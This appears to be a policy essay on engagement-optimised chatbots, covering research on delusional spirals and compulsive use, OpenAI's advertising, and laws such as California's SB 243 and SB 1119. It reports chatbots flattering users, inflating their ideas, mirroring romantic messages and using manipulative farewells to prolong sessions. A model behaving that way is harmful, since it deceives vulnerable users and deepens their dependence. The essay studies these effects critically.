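*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to label the 391,562 messages because there were too many to read closely. In a sample, the model's labels matched the majority view of human readers 78% of the time.

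More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained flattery or uncritical agreement, and 37.5% claimed grand significance for the user or the user's ideas. This fits the prediction that AI built to hold attention will praise poor work, since about half of the logs included pseudoscientific theories such as faster-than-light travel. But the researchers studied these users because something had gone wrong, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use.

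The study's most quoted result is that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Romance may keep people online, but people may also bring it up when they already plan to talk for hours. Someone who asks for a recipe will send few messages, and those are unlikely to be romantic.

Moore and colleagues compared messages at the same relative position in their conversations. At the halfway point, a 20-message conversation has 10 messages left and a 200-message conversation has 100. The comparison therefore shows mainly that romantic messages appear in longer conversations, not that conversations grew longer after them. The researchers describe the result as a correlation and allow that romantic talk could promote heavy use or result from it. A company could test whether it promotes heavy use by randomly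 assigning some users to a version that declines romance and comparing how long the two groups talk.

Within three messages of a user expressing romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too. This suggests that the chatbot follows the user's lead, which fits the prediction about tailoring to individuals. Chen and Hiniker heard of a gentler case, in which an autistic man complained that his family did not understand him and his AI companion replied that its own family had been the same. He thought the $40 he paid was worth it.

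### Whether to call it addiction

Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about compulsive chatbot use and identified three types. Some people were absorbed in role-played stories, some in a simulated friend or lover, and some in endless questions and answers. Many described conflict with the rest of their lives or relapses after trying to stop. Both are on a standard list of components of behavioural addiction.

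Critics of the term argue that there is too little evidence of serious consequences or impaired functioning, and that it risks turning an ordinary habit into an illness. The Reddit study cannot fully resolve these objections, because its researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so nearly everyone in the sample already saw their use that way. A post also contains much less information than a diagnosis requires. The closest condition in the American psychiatric manual is internet gaming disorder, a disputed category that requires a person to meet at least five of nine criteria within 12 months.

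The study shows that some people want to stop and find it hard, which is the situation the model by Kleinberg and colleagues describes. It cannot show how many people this affects, or whether a chatbot caused the trouble or filled a gap left by something else. Slot machine researchers had patients in treatment and measurable debts to study, and they still disagree about how much to blame the machine.

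### A month with ChatGPT

In a four-week trial published in 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more emotionally and spend less time with other people.

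The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but not the amount of use, which matters most here. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond a few minutes a day, so lonely people may simply have used it more. The randomised comparisons gave smaller and more mixed results. Voice at first looked better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot.

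Other research is more favourable. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that AI companions can relieve loneliness, mainly because users feel heard. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders more than being on a waiting list did. This is a weak comparison, but many people with these conditions are waiting for treatment.

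These findings are compatible with the farewell study. In one of De Freitas and colleagues' loneliness studies, the researchers had participants talk to a companion for only 15 minutes a day for a week. A chatbot can help people at that level of use and still be hard to stop using when nobody sets a limit. Flourish had no manipulative farewells, which suggests that companies can offer comfort without them. But it was also the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras, so its maker had less reason to use such tactics.

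### What OpenAI says and does

In August 2025, OpenAI issued the clearest denial by a chatbot company that it optimises for engagement. It said that it does not measure success by time spent, and that users had a commercial reason to believe this, because people whom ChatGPT helps will keep subscribing. It also pointed to its agent, which can book an appointment or summarise an inbox while the user is elsewhere, whereas a casino would not advertise a machine for letting customers leave. But OpenAI still tracked return visits, which are also a measure of engagement.

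The retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 is better evidence, because OpenAI gave something up by doing it. The prediction was that developers would give their heaviest users special attention, but OpenAI took away a model that some of its most attached users pleaded to keep. But those users were a tiny share of the total, and few companies would maintain an old model indefinitely for so small a group. There is also no sign that they brought in much of the profit, the way regulars did for casinos.

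OpenAI's video app, Sora, was a more direct attempt to hold attention. It launched in September 2025 with a feed of AI-generated clips much like TikTok's. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app, and a notice on its *Sora 2 is here* (2025) page says Sora has been unavailable since April 26. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the closure in its summary to the computing power Sora used, although its headline implies that OpenAI closed the app because it was addictive. Altman's trouble was with TikTok, which he had been studying for Sora and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday.

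According to 腾讯科技, Sora had topped Apple's app chart before its downloads declined steadily. An endless supply of generated video was apparently not enough to keep the app growing. Each new clip also costs money to generate because it uses computing power. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* later reported that OpenAI intended to bring the app back.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising has since weakened OpenAI's argument about subscriptions. Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026) quotes Altman in October 2024 saying that ads "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with the company's. ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026. By October 21, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

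Advertising still earns OpenAI little per user. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) reported at the end of August that advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year. That is less than $1 a year for each of more than a billion weekly users, compared with $240 from a subscriber who pays $20 a month. OpenAI therefore earns far more from keeping a subscriber than from a few extra minutes of a free user's time.

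How advertisers pay also affects the incentive. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, says they can pay by the view or by the click. Payment by the view rewards longer conversations, while payment by the click mostly rewards conversations about things people might buy. OpenAI's system chooses ads partly by the subject of the conversation.

In October OpenAI added picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). This brings one of the less certain predictions closer to coming true, because if each attempt can carry another ad, OpenAI could earn money when a user asks it to redo a flawed picture. Whether the ad would earn more than the extra computing costs depends on prices that OpenAI has no reason to publish.

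Ads reached different countries at different times, so OpenAI could check whether the ads changed the product. If advertising encourages engagement optimisation, closing questions and session lengths should have risen first in the countries that got ads first. The test would miss changes that OpenAI made everywhere at once, and only OpenAI has the data to run it.

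## Chatbot rules compared with the gambling and broadcasting record

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026, and there are no public measurements yet of how it has affected users. The US House of Representatives' *Addictive Design Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in July, cites a count of 11 states that passed laws on chatbots and young people's mental health in 2025 and 2026. Until someone measures the effects of these rules, the best guide is what similar rules did in gambling and broadcasting.

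| Kind of rule | Chatbot version | Nearest older rule | What the older rule did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Break notice every three hours | Pop-up after 1,000 online slot games | About 1% of the sessions it interrupted ended there |
| Parental control | Limits for minors that only a parent can lift | V-chip, which a parent had to set up | 16% of parents had used it by 2007 |
| Feature ban | List of features barred for minors | Britain's 2021 design rules for online slots | Long sessions became a smaller share of the total; reported binges did not fall |
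| Limit on use | Two hours a day | Norway's compulsory card with a loss limit | Unclear, because Norway also had far fewer machines by then |
| Audit | Check of a company's child safety policies | Audits of television ratings after 1963 | Checked the accuracy of the count and left it as the goal |

### Reminders and disclosure

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must show a notice at least every three hours of continuing conversation. The notice suggests a break and states that the chatbot is not human. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar disclosure every three hours for users of any age. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious, but does not require companies to suggest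 a break. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a pop-up after two hours. OpenAI voluntarily shows a break reminder.

The three-hour notice comes late compared with the slots pop-up, which appeared after about an hour. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) cites an estimate that Character.AI's average user spends about two hours a day on the app. Someone who spent those two hours in one sitting would not see the notice.

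Telling people that a chatbot is artificial is meant to correct a false belief, as Nevada's ruling on near misses was. But the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had set up their companions themselves and presumably knew what they were talking to. Disclosure may prevent some deception without shortening conversations.

No public trial seems to have randomly assigned break reminders to some chatbot users and not others. OpenAI could easily run one, but it would need to follow users for some weeks, since someone who ends a session after a reminder might start another an hour later. The anti-smoking messages of the late 1960s suggest that frequent reminders can work, though their effect on teenagers roughly halved after the first year.

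California has already decided to drop the three-hour notice. A second law, SB 1119, signed on September 10, 2026, replaces SB 243's special duties towards minors with much broader ones. The new duties begin on July 1, 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The law gives no date for removing the old duties, so that change should take effect on January 1, like most new California laws. Read literally, the law leaves six months in which California requires neither the old notice nor its replacement.

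### The clause on unpredictable rewards

SB 243 originally targeted rewards scheduled much like a slot machine's. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an April analysis of the bill, describes a duty to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions" or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". This clause was still in the bill in July but was gone from the September 4 version.

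It is hard to say what the clause would have banned. AI News' *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots* (2025) mentions special messages, storylines, and rare responses or personalities that users can unlock. The Assembly committee thought the clause would cover unsolicited messages such as "I miss you". Read broadly, it might have covered every chatbot, since all chatbots give answers that vary in quality. The second half of the clause could have covered useful follow-up questions.

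Josh Becker, one of the bill's authors, defended the narrower version, saying it avoided duties that were "impossible for companies to comply with" or were only paperwork. James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, blamed industry pressure and called the result "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. Both accounts could be true, but the amendments also removed outside audits, which companies could have complied with, so feasibility doesn't explain all of the cuts.

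The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected for a different reason. It argued that the clause restricted speech to every user, including adults, and that nobody had shown chatbot addiction to be serious enough to justify this. The evidence on varying answers is thin, but the evidence on hooks at the end of a conversation is much stronger, and removing the clause also removed the protection against those hooks.

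### Limits that only a parent can lift

SB 1119 restores some of that protection for minors, in more specific terms. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child return often, expressing romantic interest or using flattery out of proportion to the context. The state senate gave final approval, 39 to 0, to the bill, which is also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported it.

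The law also sets defaults for users under 18. Companies must turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions to the memory rule for users aged 16 and 17. They must limit each session to one hour and total use to two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

Unlike the V-chip, which did not protect children whose parents had never heard of it, SB 1119 keeps its limits on unless a parent lifts them, so the inattention that defeated the V-chip should help this rule. However, the parents most likely to lift the limits may be those whose children complain the most, and those children may be the heaviest users.

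The law sets a one-hour session limit but doesn't define how long a child must stay away before a new session begins. If a minute is enough, the limit only briefly interrupts use, and short breaks did not reduce gambling the way an hour's break did.

The list of banned behaviour could also push companies towards more effective ways of holding attention. In the farewell experiments, chatbots that hinted they had one more thing to say kept people longer than chatbots that pleaded. SB 1119 clearly covers a chatbot that claims to have feelings, but it is less clear whether a hint counts as discouraging a break. A company that removed the pleading and kept the hints might comply with the law and hold children's attention longer than before.

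### Banning a list of features

The Addictive Design Act would go further and bar companies from offering minors any chatbot with an "addictive design feature". The bill defines this as an element designed to mimic human behaviour, build an emotional relationship with the user or prolong use. Its examples include typing bubbles, avatars, personal information retained from earlier conversations, and conversations longer than two hours.

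Companies could check their products against such a list fairly easily, and that ease of checking was the main strength of the limits on advertising minutes in children's television. But nobody seems to have shown that typing bubbles hold anyone's attention, and the general definition depends on what a feature is designed for. A company that picked a closing question only because it won an A/B test could argue that nobody designed it to keep people talking. The examples would help a prosecutor in a case about avatars, but they don't include closing questions. China's 2025 proposal had a similar weakness, since it barred companies from making dependence a design goal.

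The bill's penalties are also odd, because it sets $5,000 per violation but counts a related series of events as one violation. IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026) reports a penalty of up to $5,000 for each affected minor, but those words are not in the bill. If a court treated one feature offered to a million minors as a related series, the penalty would total $5,000, although the government could also seek an order to remove the feature. SB 1119 does count each child, so negligently exposing 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million.

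The bill's less noticed data-sharing requirement may be more useful. Companies would have to give data to university researchers who receive federal grants to study chatbots and young people, or face a penalty of up to $10 million. Much of the uncertainty about chatbots exists because only the companies can see how people use them.

Several other federal bills overlap with this one. Congress.wiki's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would ban features designed to create compulsive use by minors. The CHATBOT Act would require parental consent and family accounts, according to the Office of Senator Curtis' *Curtis, colleagues introduce bill giving parents control over kids’ AI chatbot use*. The GUARD Act, which covers age checks and disclosure, went from committee to the full Senate in May 2026. None of these bills appears to have become law. In February 2026, the European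 Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok's design, including endless scrolling and autoplay, broke EU law, but that finding was about social media.

### What a daily limit might do

Norway's compulsory card used an account for each user and a central server that recorded what the user did. Chatbot companies already have both, so they could enforce a limit on the day a law began, without replacing any machines. The card also covered every terminal in the country because one state company ran them all, whereas SB 1119's daily limit covers only the chatbots under one operator's control. Matching the card's coverage would require a shared register of each person's use across companies, which would be a serious intrusion on privacy.

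A stake limit is harder to apply to chatbots, because most have no stake and the user mainly puts in time. A spending cap could apply directly to companion apps that sell random draws of cards. For other chatbots, a minimum delay before each reply would resemble Britain's minimum spin time, and delays slightly shortened conversations in Chai's experiment. But a delay would also annoy people who only want a quick answer, such as a recipe.

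A cap on time is the closest substitute. Suppose 100 teenagers use an app for an average of two hours a day, the figure cited for Character.AI. Sixty use it for 40 minutes, 30 for three hours and 10 for seven hours, a total of 12,000 minutes. A two-hour limit doesn't affect the 60 lightest users, but it cuts an hour from each of the 30 three-hour users and five hours from each of the 10 heaviest. Total use falls by 4,800 minutes, or 40%, and nearly two-thirds of that comes from the 10 heaviest users.

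Some of the minutes that a limit cuts from one product will move to another. If the second product is more harmful per minute, the move can cancel the benefit even when total use falls. The limit reduces total harm only if the share of minutes that move, multiplied by how many times as harmful each one becomes, is less than one.

| Share of lost minutes that move | Fall in total use | How much more harmful the new product must be to cancel the benefit |
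|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | – |
| 28% | 29% | 3.6 times |
| 50% | 20% | 2 times |
| 80% | 8% | 1.25 times |

The 28% is a rough upper estimate of the money that moved to other gambling after Norway removed its slot machines. Displacement from chatbots could easily be larger, because Norway could restrict payments to foreign gambling sites, while a free chatbot has no payment to block. A seven-hour user could also stay within the limit on each of four rival apps, or borrow a parent's account.

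Open models are the most complete way around the rules, because anyone can download one and run it on their own computer, where no company counts the minutes or refers a suicidal user to a helpline. This takes some skill and a decent computer, so probably few teenagers would do it, but those few might be the ones most attached to their companions. The calculation also treats every lost minute as equally harmful, but a teenager's seventh hour of role-play probably does more damage than the third.

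Money lost in a slot machine is nearly always a cost to the player, while three hours with a chatbot may be spent revising for an exam rather than role-playing. SB 243's definition, which SB 1119 also uses, excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. But the Assembly committee thought the law should cover general assistants, because people form attachments to them too. A 17-year-old using a general assistant to revise for an exam the next day would need a parent to lift the limit.

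California will be easier to study than Britain was, because other states can serve as a comparison. Researchers could also compare use just before and after users turn 18, when the limits end, though other things change at that age. Both comparisons require data from the companies, and SB 1119 gives researchers no right to it.

### Speech, age checks and cost

Limiting only the harmful kinds of conversation would protect the exam student, but American law makes this difficult. According to the Senate committee's analysis, a restriction based on what speech is about must be the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling purpose, and few restrictions pass that test. A rule that applies regardless of content faces an easier test. A time limit on all conversations may therefore be safer in court than a limit on romantic role-play, even though it fits the problem less well.

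Chatbot companies, unlike broadcasters, have no licence to renew, so lawmakers cannot rely on the informal pressure that produced the family viewing hour. When SB 243 reached the committee in April 2025, courts were blocking two earlier California laws on children's online services, including one on addictive feeds. An appeals court later let most of the feeds law take effect, so rules on design can survive a court challenge.

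A law signed with SB 1119 will test this again. It requires social media companies either to stop offering features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 or to keep those users off the platform. Lecher reports that the EFF thinks the law's definition of addictive features is so broad that it amounts to a ban on social media for that age group.

Age limits also require companies to know who is a child. Britain can set a different stake limit for people under 25 because online casinos already check their customers' identity. Under SB 1119, a chatbot company can rely on age information from the user's device or app store, or apply the protections to everybody. Applying them to everybody avoids checking children's ages, but adults would then have to show they were adults to get more than two hours. TechNet, a technology trade group, called age verification costly and intrusive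 when it opposed SB 243.

TechNet and its allies also objected to the definition of a companion chatbot, and asked whether a mock job interview met a user's "social needs". The committee replied that an interview tool would not normally replace a core relationship, and pointed to a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT. That is a fair answer about ChatGPT, but companies still have to guess whether the definition covers products in between. Cost is a more practical worry. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), a group representing startups argued that SB 1119 would burden them disproportionately. The final law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its audits until 2032, which helps startups but leaves most companion apps unaudited until then.

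### Lawsuits after the harm

A lawsuit can cover a feature that no legislator thought to list. It is also based on harm, the outcome on which the older rules left the least evidence. SB 243 lets users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. TechNet warned that this would punish trivial faults, such as a late reminder, but users must show that the fault actually injured them.

Tech Policy Press reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. Plaintiffs have had some success with similar arguments about social media. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the case in which the plaintiff's lawyer had compared their apps to casinos. Focusing on design rather than particular posts helps plaintiffs avoid some free-speech objections, but a chatbot's design is harder to separate from its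 words.

Lawsuits are slow, and a plaintiff has to prove that the product caused the harm, which is hard even for slot machines. A small company may also be unable to pay damages. Futurism reported that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October while it faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors. A large company can treat damages as a cost of business.

### Auditing what a model is trained for

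None of the rules so far changes the measure companies use to choose between versions of a chatbot. Audits of television ratings similarly left audience size as the networks' goal.

SB 1119's audits are broader but still don't examine the measure directly. The first audits are due by January 2029, and then every two years. An outside auditor must check whether a company has policies for each requirement of the law and follows them. The full report is confidential, but the public gets a summary. A June 2026 draft would have required annual audits and given qualified researchers access to anonymised results.

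That draft also came closer to addressing the training objective. It defined a sycophantic response as one that validates the user "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", while the final law refers only to excessive praise. The final version is easier to enforce because an auditor can judge excessive praise by reading conversations. But the draft's wording would have given the auditor a reason to look at training records and A/B tests, and would have covered flattery that a company had selected unintentionally.

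An audit of the objective would need to establish which user signals enter the reward, how much weight each has, and which measures decide whether a version is released. Developers generally keep records of these. In Meta's experiment, the weight on predicted hearts largely explained the cheerful goodbyes, so an auditor who knew the weights would have known where to look. Checking only the reward would not be enough, because a company can train a model on helpfulness alone and still release whichever version brings people back most often.

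A company told not to reward minutes of use could evade the rule by rewarding thumbs-up clicks or next-day return. Both signals contributed to ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. Banning every such signal would be a mistake, because a useful product also brings people back and developers need to know when users dislike an answer. Averages can also hide the worst effects, as in simulations by Williams and colleagues in which a model gave bad advice only to a small minority of users.

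A better rule might let companies measure use but require a second measure that can stop a release, as learning did for *Sesame Street*. For a chatbot, the second measure could be how the heaviest 5% of users are doing after a month, compared with similar people who got the previous version. Someone other than the company would have to choose this measure. When American stations could decide what counted as educational, some counted *The Jetsons*. SB 1119 similarly lets each company choose its own methods for assessing risk, provided it explains them.

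Lawmakers could instead try to change how companies earn money. Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act introduced in US House* describes a bill that would ban the use of personal data to target advertising at users of any age. This would make each advertisement less valuable, but it might not remove the reason to prolong a conversation. If the ban allowed advertisements based on the subject of the current conversation, as SB 1119 does for children, a company paid per ad view would still earn more from a longer conversation.
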